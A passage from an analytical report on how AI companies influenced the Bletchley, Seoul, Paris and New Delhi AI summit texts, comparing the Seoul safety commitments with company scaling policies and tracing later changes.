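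### What the Bletchley record can show

Company influence is easiest to demonstrate in the nine headings, because officials said where six of them came from. For the other documents, the published record shows who had a chance to influence the text, but not whether or how they did. The most useful additional evidence would be the reviewers' comments on the discussion paper, the list of people who received the draft Declaration, and any earlier versions of the testing statement.

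Criticism of companies in a finished text is also weaker evidence of independence than it looks. The annex's remarks about commercial motives show that company staff either had no veto or did not use one, but an earlier draft could have been harsher.

Still, contact with company staff does not seem to have been enough to soften a text. The annex contains the sharpest remarks about companies of any of these documents, even though 15 of its contributors came from companies. The Declaration lost its strongest language on loss of control with no known company involvement. The most likely reason is that government scientists were free to be blunt in a paper that was "not a statement of government policy", while diplomats had to find wording that both China and the United States would accept.

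## How far the Seoul commitments took over the companies' own policies

In Seoul, six months after Bletchley, companies signed commitments about their own conduct. Of the 16 original signatories, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published detailed policies on the same subject, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, the successor to the testing group ARC Evals. Comparing the commitments with those three policies is the best available way to judge how much the companies contributed to the text.

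### What the signatories promised

Nine of the original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu (China). On 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, were joining.

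The companies affirmed eight existing good practices, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses and protecting unreleased model weights. They also committed to three outcomes, which the full text in AGORA divides into eight numbered points.

| Outcome | Point | What each company promises |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | I | Assess risks before releasing a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
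| | II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and monitor how close a model is to them |
| | III | Explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds |
| | IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and stop if no safeguards can keep the risk below it |
| | V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this |
| Accountability | VI | Keep to points I to V, and assign staff and resources to them |
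| Transparency | VII | Tell the public how it carries out points I to VI, with exceptions |
| | VIII | Explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess its risks and its framework |

Points III and IV both depend on point II, under which each company decides for itself what level of risk is intolerable. Companies agreed that they "will" set out thresholds, but only that they "should" define them with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". A company in California could ask the US government for its views, reject them and still keep its promise. It would still have to explain publicly how it chose each threshold and give specific examples of intolerable situations. The signatories also accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but did not specify who should be able to do so.

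The strongest promise is in Point IV, where companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case where they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. Including development matters because someone could steal a dangerous model before its release.

But the promise is only as strict as the threshold the company sets. Suppose a company decides in 2024 that a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon would be intolerable. Two years later it builds such a model, and its safeguards fail in tests. Under point IV it must stop. But if it first rewrites its policy so that only a model able to design a new pathogen is intolerable, it can argue that it may continue. The signatories agreed that their approaches "may evolve", provided they explain the changes publicly.

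Under point VII, a company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk. Few people would object to keeping the recipe for a weapon out of a test report. The company may also withhold sensitive commercial information if it judges the harm from disclosure disproportionate to the benefit to society. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* pointed out this limit when the text appeared. The commercial exception is much wider, and a company might apply it to the number of people it employs on safety or to a test that a profitable product nearly failed. The company should still share more detail with trusted actors such as its home government, again "as appropriate".

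The commitments cover only frontier models, so a company whose models trail the leading ones could argue that none of its models are covered. The signatories also did not define "severe risks."

### The drafting record

No British or Korean official, company employee or member of METR's staff has given a public account of who wrote which words. The remarks in the UK government's announcement are inconsistent on this point. South Korea's minister gave the companies part of the credit for the commitments, but Aidan Gomez of Cohere thanked the governments for "developing a framework", and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, praised their leadership in establishing the commitments. Amazon and OpenAI said they were glad or proud to "endorse" the text, which they could have said whether or not they had helped to write it. Guests at a summit also tend to thank their hosts, so none of these remarks is strong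 evidence of who wrote the text.

AGORA's catalogue classifies the voluntary commitments as a document "proposed by a private-sector company". This is a cataloguing label, and the entry contains no information about how the commitments were drafted.

A journalist who attended the summit wrote in The Guardian's *TechScape* (2024) that the agreements were "largely set in stone" by the time delegates reached South Korea. There is no record of what the companies argued for in the preceding weeks.

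METR's policy director, Chris Painter, gave the closest thing to a first-hand account in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025). He recalled that METR first formulated this request to companies in early 2023, with input from advisers including Paul Christiano. He said the Seoul signatories had committed to "a very similar set of ideas", and that METR directly advises many companies on their policies. He did not say that METR had drafted the Seoul text or commented on it.

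Someone probably copied the list of eight good practices in the Seoul commitments from an American document. All eight cover the same ground as promises that leading developers made to the White House in July 2023, six of which had also supplied headings for the Bletchley safety policies. The spelling is another small clue, since the list has "incentivize" and "prioritize" while most of the text has British forms such as "organisations" and "behaviours". The companies were therefore repeating what some of them had already promised, although the US government had obtained those promises.

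### Four clauses beside three older policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic placed its own models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks designed to reveal early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Each level came with rules for security and release. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities.

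OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) took a different approach, rating each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. In the weapons area, a model would rate high if it gave someone with basic training, such as an introductory university course in biology, enough help to create a threat. It would rate critical if it gave anyone enough help to create a known threat. OpenAI then rated the model again with its safeguards in place. It would release the model only if this second rating was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if the rating was high or lower.

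The two companies could therefore treat the same model differently while following policies that both fit the Seoul text. If a model could help a biology student make a weapon, and its safeguards did not work, OpenAI could not release it but could go on developing it. Anthropic would probably have put the model at level 3, and could have continued training it only if the company's security could stop most thieves from taking the weights.

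Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, four days before the commitments. It defined "critical capability levels" at which a model might cause severe harm without extra safeguards.

| Clause in the Seoul text | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company sets its own thresholds (II) | Own safety levels | Own ratings in four areas | Own capability levels | Company practice |
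| No development or release if safeguards cannot keep the risk below a threshold (IV) | Pause training or delay release until safeguards catch up | No release above "medium" and no further development above "high", counting safeguards | Pause, or take other steps, if safeguards are not ready | Company practice |
| Home governments give input on thresholds, as appropriate (II) | Advice from ARC Evals and other experts | Company sets the ratings | Company sets the levels | Probably governments |
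| Explain how, if at all, outsiders help assess risks (VIII) | Outside experts help design tests | Plans for outside audits | Plans to explore a role for outsiders | Company practice, in a weaker form |

The clauses on thresholds and on stopping closely resemble what the three companies had already promised. Under a note in the Seoul text, companies can define thresholds by a model's abilities, by estimates of risk or by the safeguards in place, among other things. This covers both Anthropic's levels, which depend on what a model can do, and OpenAI's final ratings, which depend on the risk that remains after safeguards. Neither company had to change its limits to comply. Shortly before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) restated the release and development limits from its 2023 framework to describe how it was meeting its commitments.

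The resemblance doesn't prove that company staff wrote these clauses, because the ideas didn't start with the companies. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired its own policy. OpenAI's framework also acknowledged other organisations' work on responsible scaling policies. British officials had put similar ideas into their guidance for the Bletchley summit. A civil servant could have written points II and IV from that guidance and ARC Evals' published account, without speaking to any company.

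The vocabulary also differs. The Seoul text contains neither Anthropic's safety levels nor OpenAI's ratings, and terms such as "residual risks" come from ordinary risk management. Google DeepMind's case is harder still to interpret because its framework appeared so close to the summit that its staff may already have had the Seoul text when they finished it.

### What governments added and what is missing

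The clauses about governments most likely came from officials. None of the three companies had given its home government a role in choosing its thresholds, and a company would have had little reason to propose one. Under point II, thresholds should also align with international agreements that the company's home government has joined, an idea more likely to have come from a diplomat than an engineer.

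In 2023, the British government had asked companies for more than they later promised at Seoul. Its guidance for the Bletchley summit included telling the authorities when a model reached a threshold. The Seoul signatories promised only to share, "as appropriate", details they could not publish. In return for less strict terms, officials got public promises from 16 companies, whereas the guidance had let companies choose which practices to adopt.

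The Seoul text is also looser than the companies' own policies in places. Anthropic had defined a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model. OpenAI's definition covered economic damage on the same scale, or severe harm to many people. The Seoul signatories did not adopt either definition. OpenAI's framework also mentioned third-party audits, while a company could comply with point VIII by truthfully explaining that it involved no outsiders. The Seoul wording may be weaker because the organisers needed a text that companies from six countries would sign, and most of those companies had no detailed policy. The need for agreement among states may similarly explain the milder wording of the Bletchley Declaration.

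The Seoul commitments don't include outside verification, penalties for companies that break them, or a common risk threshold, all of which critics wanted. Companies can therefore set different thresholds, as Anthropic and OpenAI did.

Governments left the common threshold to a separate statement. According to The Guardian, 27 nations and the EU agreed in Seoul to develop shared thresholds for the risks of frontier AI. The UK government said the aim was to develop proposals "alongside AI companies, civil society, and academia" in time for discussion before the Paris summit, so companies would have a say in the common thresholds too. IAPS had suggested tying safety levels to a yearly probability. For instance, a model could be classed at Anthropic's fourth level if its risk before safeguards exceeded 0.01% a year. Outsiders could use such a number to compare companies, but only if someone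 could reliably estimate such a small probability.

### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

A day after the commitments, 14 companies, six Korean and eight foreign, agreed to a second text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024). Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Samsung agreed to both. Cisco joined the pledge in August.

The two texts have little in common. In the pledge, companies promised to keep investing in state-of-the-art models, to work with start-ups and small firms, to train people and to offer services to vulnerable groups. On safety, they promised internal risk policies, research and responses to incidents. They set no thresholds, did not name any circumstances in which they would stop and accepted no deadline for publishing a framework. They also supported governments' efforts to widen access to computing power and valuable data, which would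 benefit many AI companies.

The Guardian's reporter found that the British government promoted the frontier commitments, while South Korea's delegation treated the pledge as a significant achievement. He guessed that the focus on frontier AI had "slightly short-changed" the Korean technology sector, since only two Korean companies had signed the frontier commitments.

This contrast is some of the best evidence on who shaped the commitments. Within two days, eight companies accepted both a text about catastrophe and a text about growth, and each text matched the priorities of the governments promoting it. If the companies had controlled the agenda, they would have had little reason to produce two such different documents, so the hosts probably chose the subject of each. The evidence doesn't show who chose the details, and the Korean companies may have asked their government for a pledge that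 suited them.

### Two readings of the commitments

Supporters argue that governments took the strictest practice in the industry and spread it to companies without a policy. Before Seoul, those companies could treat Anthropic's promise to pause as a matter for Anthropic alone, but at the summit 16 companies made a similar promise. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, praised the hosts for making developers worldwide adopt the "state of the art" in safety. Ben Garfinkel of GovAI expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

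Painter gives a practical reason why a written policy might change a company. Managers tend to see the teams that build new models as the source of the company's products, and safety and security as a worthwhile extra. But if the company has promised not to proceed without certain safeguards, a shortage of security staff could delay its next model. He says he has seen such policies lead to hiring and security spending that companies would otherwise have put off.

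Critics object that the same text made it standard for companies to set their own limits. Francine Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told The Guardian that it was "problematic" for companies to decide what is dangerous and then choose what to do about it. In this view, governments that wanted to look active could point to 16 signatures and put off legislation. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and gave no date.

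Some supporters saw the companies' self-set limits as only a starting point. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models, but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, hoped the text would lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

Both readings fit the wording, since point II gives companies without a policy a new duty but lets them decide its content. The readings differ over what governments would have done without the commitments. There is no evidence that ministers in Seoul had a binding rule ready and dropped it because companies offered a voluntary one. Critics have better evidence for the narrower complaint that the British government accepted less than the arrangement it had described six months earlier, which included reports to the authorities.

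### What the signatories did next

The number of companies with frameworks supports the argument that Seoul spread the practice. According to Bengio's second key update, at least 12 companies had one by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year before. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists 12, ten of them from the original 16 signatories. Seven of those ten wrote their first detailed policy after signing the commitment to do so: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. They may have had other reasons, such as customers' questions or coming laws.

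METR also lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none in mid-2026, more than a year after the signatories' own deadline.

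The quality of the frameworks varies widely. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) graded them and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice of its peers would score 51%, almost three times the median. That gap would be much smaller if the Seoul commitments had led every company to adopt the strictest practices in full. Expert graders for the Future of Life Institute's index found that xAI, which wrote its framework after signing, had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, although Point IV calls for one.

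Thresholds have sometimes led companies to act. The second key update records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models might help someone make a biological weapon. The policies were meant to work this way, but all three companies had one before Seoul, so the episode is stronger evidence that those policies work than that the commitments do.

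The Future of Life Institute's panel reported in July 2026 that four leading developers had retreated from promises to pause. Anthropic had replaced a promise to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors did. OpenAI had left room to relax its requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Meta had no detailed policy before Seoul, so it had both made its promise to pause and weakened it since signing. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

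The institute campaigns for strong measures against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that several of the institute's seven reviewers share its concerns. They include Stuart Russell, who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The grades reflect the reviewers' judgement, and the institute relied mainly on public information. Mistral, which received the lowest score, told Axios that the index penalised companies that release open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. It is easier to check whether a company changed its promise, because the old and new policies are public.

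OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, is weaker in some respects, but the company still refuses to release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it requires safeguards during development for a "Critical" one. The clearest loosening is that OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI reasons that its own caution may achieve less once a similar danger is already available elsewhere.

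In February 2026, Anthropic presented version 3.0 of its policy as a response to practical problems and more than two years of experience with earlier versions. By April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contained recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. It also provided for published risk reports and external reviewers. Anthropic thus loosened the strictest promise in the Seoul text but added outside review, which the Seoul text does not require.

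The reasoning about competitors predates these changes. METR's original proposal had an escape clause that let a developer continue if it believed other companies' models had already made the danger intolerable, and that stopping alone would not help and might make matters worse. The developer was then supposed to notify the authorities, call for the state to intervene and tell its staff and the public how serious the danger was. Some companies' policies had similar language, according to Painter. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that each could verify.

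This is a serious argument, since a company that stops alone may lose business to less careful rivals without making anyone safer. But it applied equally in May 2024, when the companies signed point IV without any exception for competitors. Anthropic had rejected a related excuse in 2023, when it refused to count other companies' dangerous models in judging whether its own made matters worse. It wrote that other models posing a risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

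The missing exception is also evidence about who shaped point IV. Company staff writing the clause purely to protect their employers could have copied the exception from METR's proposal. Either the governments kept it out, or the companies did not expect to need it so soon. The retreat two years later makes it less likely that point IV simply recorded what companies were comfortable promising.

It is unclear whether the four companies have broken the commitments. Point IV makes no exception for what competitors do, so a company that went ahead with a model that posed intolerable risks because a rival had done the same would appear to breach it. No one has shown that any of the four has done this. The four have changed their policies, which the commitments allow if signatories publicly explain their reasons. In a binding agreement, a court or regulator could decide which passage prevails,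 but nobody has that role under these commitments.

Laws are beginning to require some of what the Seoul signatories left out. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company still writes its own framework, but it now has a legal duty to do so. An Illinois law, SB 315, goes further and requires independent audits, according to the Future of Life Institute.

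## What companies shaped at the Paris and New Delhi summits

The Seoul signatories had promised to publish their safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit in February 2025. By then France had renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit and widened it to cover innovation and economic opportunity. Companies came to Paris as investors, funders and partners in new projects. These roles are fairly well documented, but there is much less evidence that companies affected the leaders' statement.

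### The leaders' statement and the two refusals

Companies' clearest opportunity to influence the preparations was the working group on governance, where they made up seven of the 52 participants. According to Singh and Verdier, its co-chairs, the group understood from the outset that governance could take forms other than regulation, such as codes of conduct and voluntary commitments. Companies had reason to like this, but large developers had less reason to welcome the group's inclusion of market structure among the issues that needed attention. The group then compiled a review of governance initiatives from participants' declarations. The rapporteurs did not publish the review because they could not verify the declarations, but they left it available to the group's members, including the seven companies.

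EU officials had begun arranging approval of the AI Action Summit statement by 4 February, six days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The version that EU delegations received on 7 February had only "a minor update in the title". Speeches and meetings in Paris therefore probably came too late to change the wording, although companies could have lobbied governments earlier.

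The only reported demand to keep severe risk out of the Paris statement came from the US government. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs Cambridge's AI FAR research group, discusses it in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British security think tank RUSI. He cites a report in The Times that the US did not want the statement to mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The US did not get everything it wanted, because the final text mentions AI's energy use, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

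The US then refused to sign the statement. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Many observers guessed that the statement's language on diversity and inclusion was another reason.

Britain gave nearly the opposite explanation, saying the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. A minister, Twycross (2025), repeated this five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street denied following Washington. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* also questions whether the wish to please Washington fully explains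 the refusal, and looks for domestic causes.

UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal but did not claim to have brought it about. It asked how to balance environmental responsibility with the industry's need for energy, and hoped the government would now explore the "more pragmatic solutions" UKAI had been calling for.

### Funds and coalitions launched in Paris

Companies had a larger part in the projects announced alongside the statement. They paid for some and only lent their names to others.

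| Initiative | Purpose | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI | A $400 million partnership for public-interest AI, including data and open-source tools | Google and Salesforce helped to fund it; other firms and their executives endorsed it |
| ROOST | Open-source tools for online safety, starting with child protection | Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox helped to found it |
| Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI | Reducing AI's environmental impact | 37 technology companies joined |
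| EU AI Champions | Spreading AI through European industry | European companies launched it, and more than 60 signed up |

Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists Google and Salesforce as core partners, alongside the French government and several foundations. The chief executives of Mistral AI and Hugging Face were among 11 industry figures who signed an open letter of support. Current AI's plans included tools for auditing AI, so Google was helping to fund work that outsiders might use to examine its products.

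ROOST is the best-documented case of company staff helping to build something. In *Launching ROOST*, François thanks employees of the founding companies by name and says it could not have started without its founding partners, which were companies and several foundations. William Isaac of Google DeepMind, who had reviewed the Bletchley discussion paper, was one of the staff involved in the earlier discussions. ROOST began with $28 million, and Roblox agreed to co-chair its technical committee and share its own safety software. François also thanks President Macron's team for making ROOST "a key outcome" of the summit. ROOST's tools deal with existing harms, such as online child sexual abuse, so OpenAI and Google did not use the summit only to talk about distant dangers.

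France and two UN agencies led the environmental coalition, which had 91 partners, according to the French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). Nvidia, IBM and Mistral joined, but membership required no binding or financial commitment, as Data Center Dynamics' *Data center operators, suppliers and chip designers form Coalition for Sustainable AI* reports.

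The European industry initiative was the most commercial of the four. One of its backers, Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of the investment firm General Catalyst, wanted Europe to lead in "applied AI", according to Euronews' *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit* (2025). Airbus, Siemens, Volkswagen and Mistral signed up. Most of these companies use AI rather than build general-purpose models, so the push for adoption in Paris came from users of AI as well as developers.

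### The deadline for safety frameworks

Mistral supported three of the four Paris projects without publishing the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. Ten of the original signatories did publish frameworks, all by March 2025 and within weeks of the deadline, according to an updated METR report.

Some companies published a framework but did not meet every commitment. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the 16 original signatories just after the deadline of 10 February. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, summarises the results as six companies fully meeting the commitments, four partly meeting them and six falling short. The Midas Project placed Meta and xAI among the ten that had not fulfilled every part, although both had published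 a framework. It also found all the companies' thresholds vague.

The deadline still seems to have had an effect. More than half of the 12 or more frameworks counted in Bengio's second key update, a UK government publication, date from 2025. METR had already counted 12 by March, including those of two companies that joined after Seoul. If both counts cover the same companies, at least seven frameworks appeared in the first three months of 2025, close to the summit. Companies that had missed the deadline apparently felt little pressure to catch up, since in November *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counted eight without a framework.

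The Paris summit did not examine the frameworks. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that its programme excluded any follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled that participating organisations hurriedly arranged presentations in hotels around Paris, and that the Report was discussed in what he called a back room. All three writers were disappointed because they want summits to give more attention to severe risk, but their accounts agree on what the programme left out.

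This omission helped companies that had broken their promise, because nobody asked them to explain themselves in front of ministers. It also meant that companies that had a framework lost an official audience for it. No public account suggests that a signatory asked France to leave the subject out.

### Anthropic's complaint

Anthropic published the sharpest criticism of the Paris summit by any AI developer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted the next one to prioritize keeping democracies ahead in AI, the technology's security risks, and its economic effects. The security risks included biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems acting on their own. Amodei was pleased that companies had promised safety plans, but believed that governments needed to enforce transparency about those plans and make it easier for outsiders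 to measure the dangers.

Amodei's statement supports part of the claim that companies steer summits towards extreme risks, because a leading developer publicly asked for that focus. But Anthropic did not get what it wanted in either the summit's statement or its programme. If companies choose the agenda, it is hard to explain why one of the most prominent of them was so unhappy with it.

The complaint also counts against the broader claim that companies steer summits away from safety. Anthropic asked for more attention to severe risk and for legal duties that would apply to itself. A company trying to avoid regulation would have had little reason to ask for these, though other developers may have preferred a quieter summit. Amodei also called for more attention to the governance of chip supplies, to keep authoritarian countries from gaining a military lead. That could hold back Anthropic's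 Chinese competitors, whatever its value for security.

The Paris summit was a rough test of whether talk of catastrophe takes attention from present harms. If it does, removing that talk should have made room for them. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, welcomed the move away from existential threats, and Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, were glad that AI's sustainability had entered international politics. But Ó hÉigeartaigh found discussion of current harms "notably muted" as well. Much of the time went to investment and growth, which suggests that campaigners on both present and future harms had been competing with those subjects for attention.

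### The New Delhi commitments

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the Frontier AI Impact Commitments in New Delhi, and the companies endorsed them, according to Fortune. Seven of the companies that The Asia Group lists, including Amazon and Cohere, had also signed the Seoul commitments. The Indian participants included Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

The companies made two promises. The first, "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage", is to study how people use their systems and publish anonymous, combined results, so that policymakers can follow the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The second is to improve tests of how well AI works in different languages and cultures. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* gives its title as "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations".

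| | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Severe risks from frontier models | AI's economic use and its performance across languages |
| What companies publish | A safety framework with thresholds | Combined data on how people use AI |
| When a company must stop | When safeguards cannot keep risks below its thresholds | No such condition |
| Deadline | The Paris summit | The next summit, for the usage data |

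The New Delhi promises are easier to keep, since no result could require a company to hold back a model. They still have some value for safety. A test in Hindi might reveal that a safeguard works only in English, and usage data might show a job disappearing sooner than official statistics do. Stuart Russell told Fortune it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was less satisfied, saying that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of these had appeared in the official outcome.

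Neither Fortune nor The Asia Group reports who proposed the two topics. The promise on usage data resembles the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks the kinds of work people use Anthropic's models for. Anthropic released the index in the week of the Paris summit, and Amodei urged governments to do similar monitoring. A year later, several of Anthropic's competitors promised to publish data of this kind. In the Seoul commitments, too, an existing company practice became a promise by many companies. But officials worried about jobs could easily have had the same idea, and the Indian ministry presented the promise as a way to "generate evidence that supports policymaking", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

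The promise on languages fits India's interests more closely. AI companies have served many of India's languages poorly, and at the summit Sarvam released models covering 22 of them. Foreign companies could also gain, because better performance in Indian languages would help them sell in India. Anthropic said at the summit that India had become its second-largest market.

Amodei had wanted three subjects at the top of the agenda. The companies' promises covered the economic one but not severe risk, and Anthropic still endorsed them.

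Switzerland has announced that it will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, when the usage data are due. Companies are expected to report their progress through existing channels, such as the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 started. Geneva could repeat what happened in Paris if its organisers leave the results off the programme.

### Why the agenda changed

Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the summits gradually broadened beyond Bletchley's focus on existential risk. People attribute the change to the host governments' economic aims, the new US administration or pressure from companies.

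The dates suggest that the summit hosts started the shift to a broader agenda. The organisers of the Seoul summit added innovation and inclusivity in May 2024. The Paris working group, which took a broad view of governance from the start, met for seven months before the February 2025 summit, so it must have begun work around the middle of 2024. Donald Trump won the US election that November and took office three weeks before the summit. His administration could press for changes to the wording, but it came in too late to have started the shift.

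Both hosts also had much to gain economically. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI at the Paris summit, which Campos and Touzet called "a successful fundraiser". In New Delhi, Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion for AI and related technology within two years. But economic ambition cannot be the whole explanation, because the British government was also promoting AI as a source of growth when it held a summit about safety. The French organisers seem to have taken the risks less seriously. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled speakers dismissing existential risk in similar terms from the opening address onwards.

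The change of US administration better explains why it became so hard to bring severe risk back to the summits. In New Delhi, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected centralised oversight of AI and encouraged other countries to build on American technology. The US still endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, so it objected to particular kinds of text rather than to summit declarations in general.

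There is less evidence of company pressure. Companies supplied much of the money that made an investment summit attractive, which gave them a strong position with the hosts. On the day Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi commitments, Prime Minister Narendra Modi chaired a roundtable with chief executives. According to The Asia Group, that meeting and the executives' other talks with Indian leaders centred on investment, joint research and supply chains. A host who wants such investment may avoid awkward subjects without being asked to. Companies may also have influenced the US position through private lobbying, but the public accounts of the two summits do not document it.

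The companies also wanted different things. At New Delhi, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, warned governments and hospitals against depending on outside providers who could switch off their AI. That argument suits a French company competing with American ones, and it conflicts with what Kratsios was offering on behalf of the US.

Some AI safety advocates had meanwhile stopped relying on the main summit for progress. After Paris, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that it would be a mistake to steer the Indian meeting back to Bletchley's aims, because mixing extreme risk with growth and social harms would weaken the work on all of them. He preferred separate talks on security. Campos and Touzet suggested splitting future summits into two tracks, one for frontier AI governance and one for AI's public benefits.

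## What changed between editions of the Report

The interim edition of May 2024 is a useful baseline because no company reviewed it. In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that his team had "intentionally excluded" private-sector input "to avoid conflicts of interest". He acknowledged that companies had driven most recent advances and did relevant research, and invited them to submit evidence for the next edition. Companies then commented on drafts of the January 2025 and February 2026 editions. If their comments tilted the Report, comparing those editions with the interim one should show some of that tilt.

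Many of the differences between editions probably have nothing to do with companies, because the interim team had about six months and later teams had more research to draw on.

### The risk topics in each edition

The contents pages show which risks had a section of their own.

| Risk topic | Interim, May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content that harms people | Yes | Yes | Yes, with "criminal activity" added to the heading |
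| Manipulation of opinion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes, under "dual use science" | Yes | Yes |
| Unreliable products | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jobs and wages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Global AI divide | Yes | Yes | No |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | Yes | Yes | No; single points of failure moved to another chapter |
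| Environment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copyright | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human autonomy | No | No | Yes |

Companies first reviewed a draft for the 2025 edition, which kept sections on all 13 topics from the interim edition. Some sections that developers might have wanted shortened grew. The environment section, where Bengio had promised more detail, became the longest risk section at 11 pages. It includes Meta's own estimate that training one family of its models had caused emissions equivalent to 11,380 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

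The 2026 edition dropped its separate sections on six topics, which had filled 38 of the 87 pages on particular risks in 2025. Bengio and colleagues focused instead on "emerging risks", meaning those "that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". Loss of control became the longest topic, with 8 of 51 pages, compared with 10 of 87 the year before.

The share of the text about loss of control grew between editions, and loss of control was mostly a future danger when the Report was finished. Biased outputs, privacy violations and emissions come from products already in use. The change therefore fits the charge that companies distract readers from present harms better than the charge that they play risks down.

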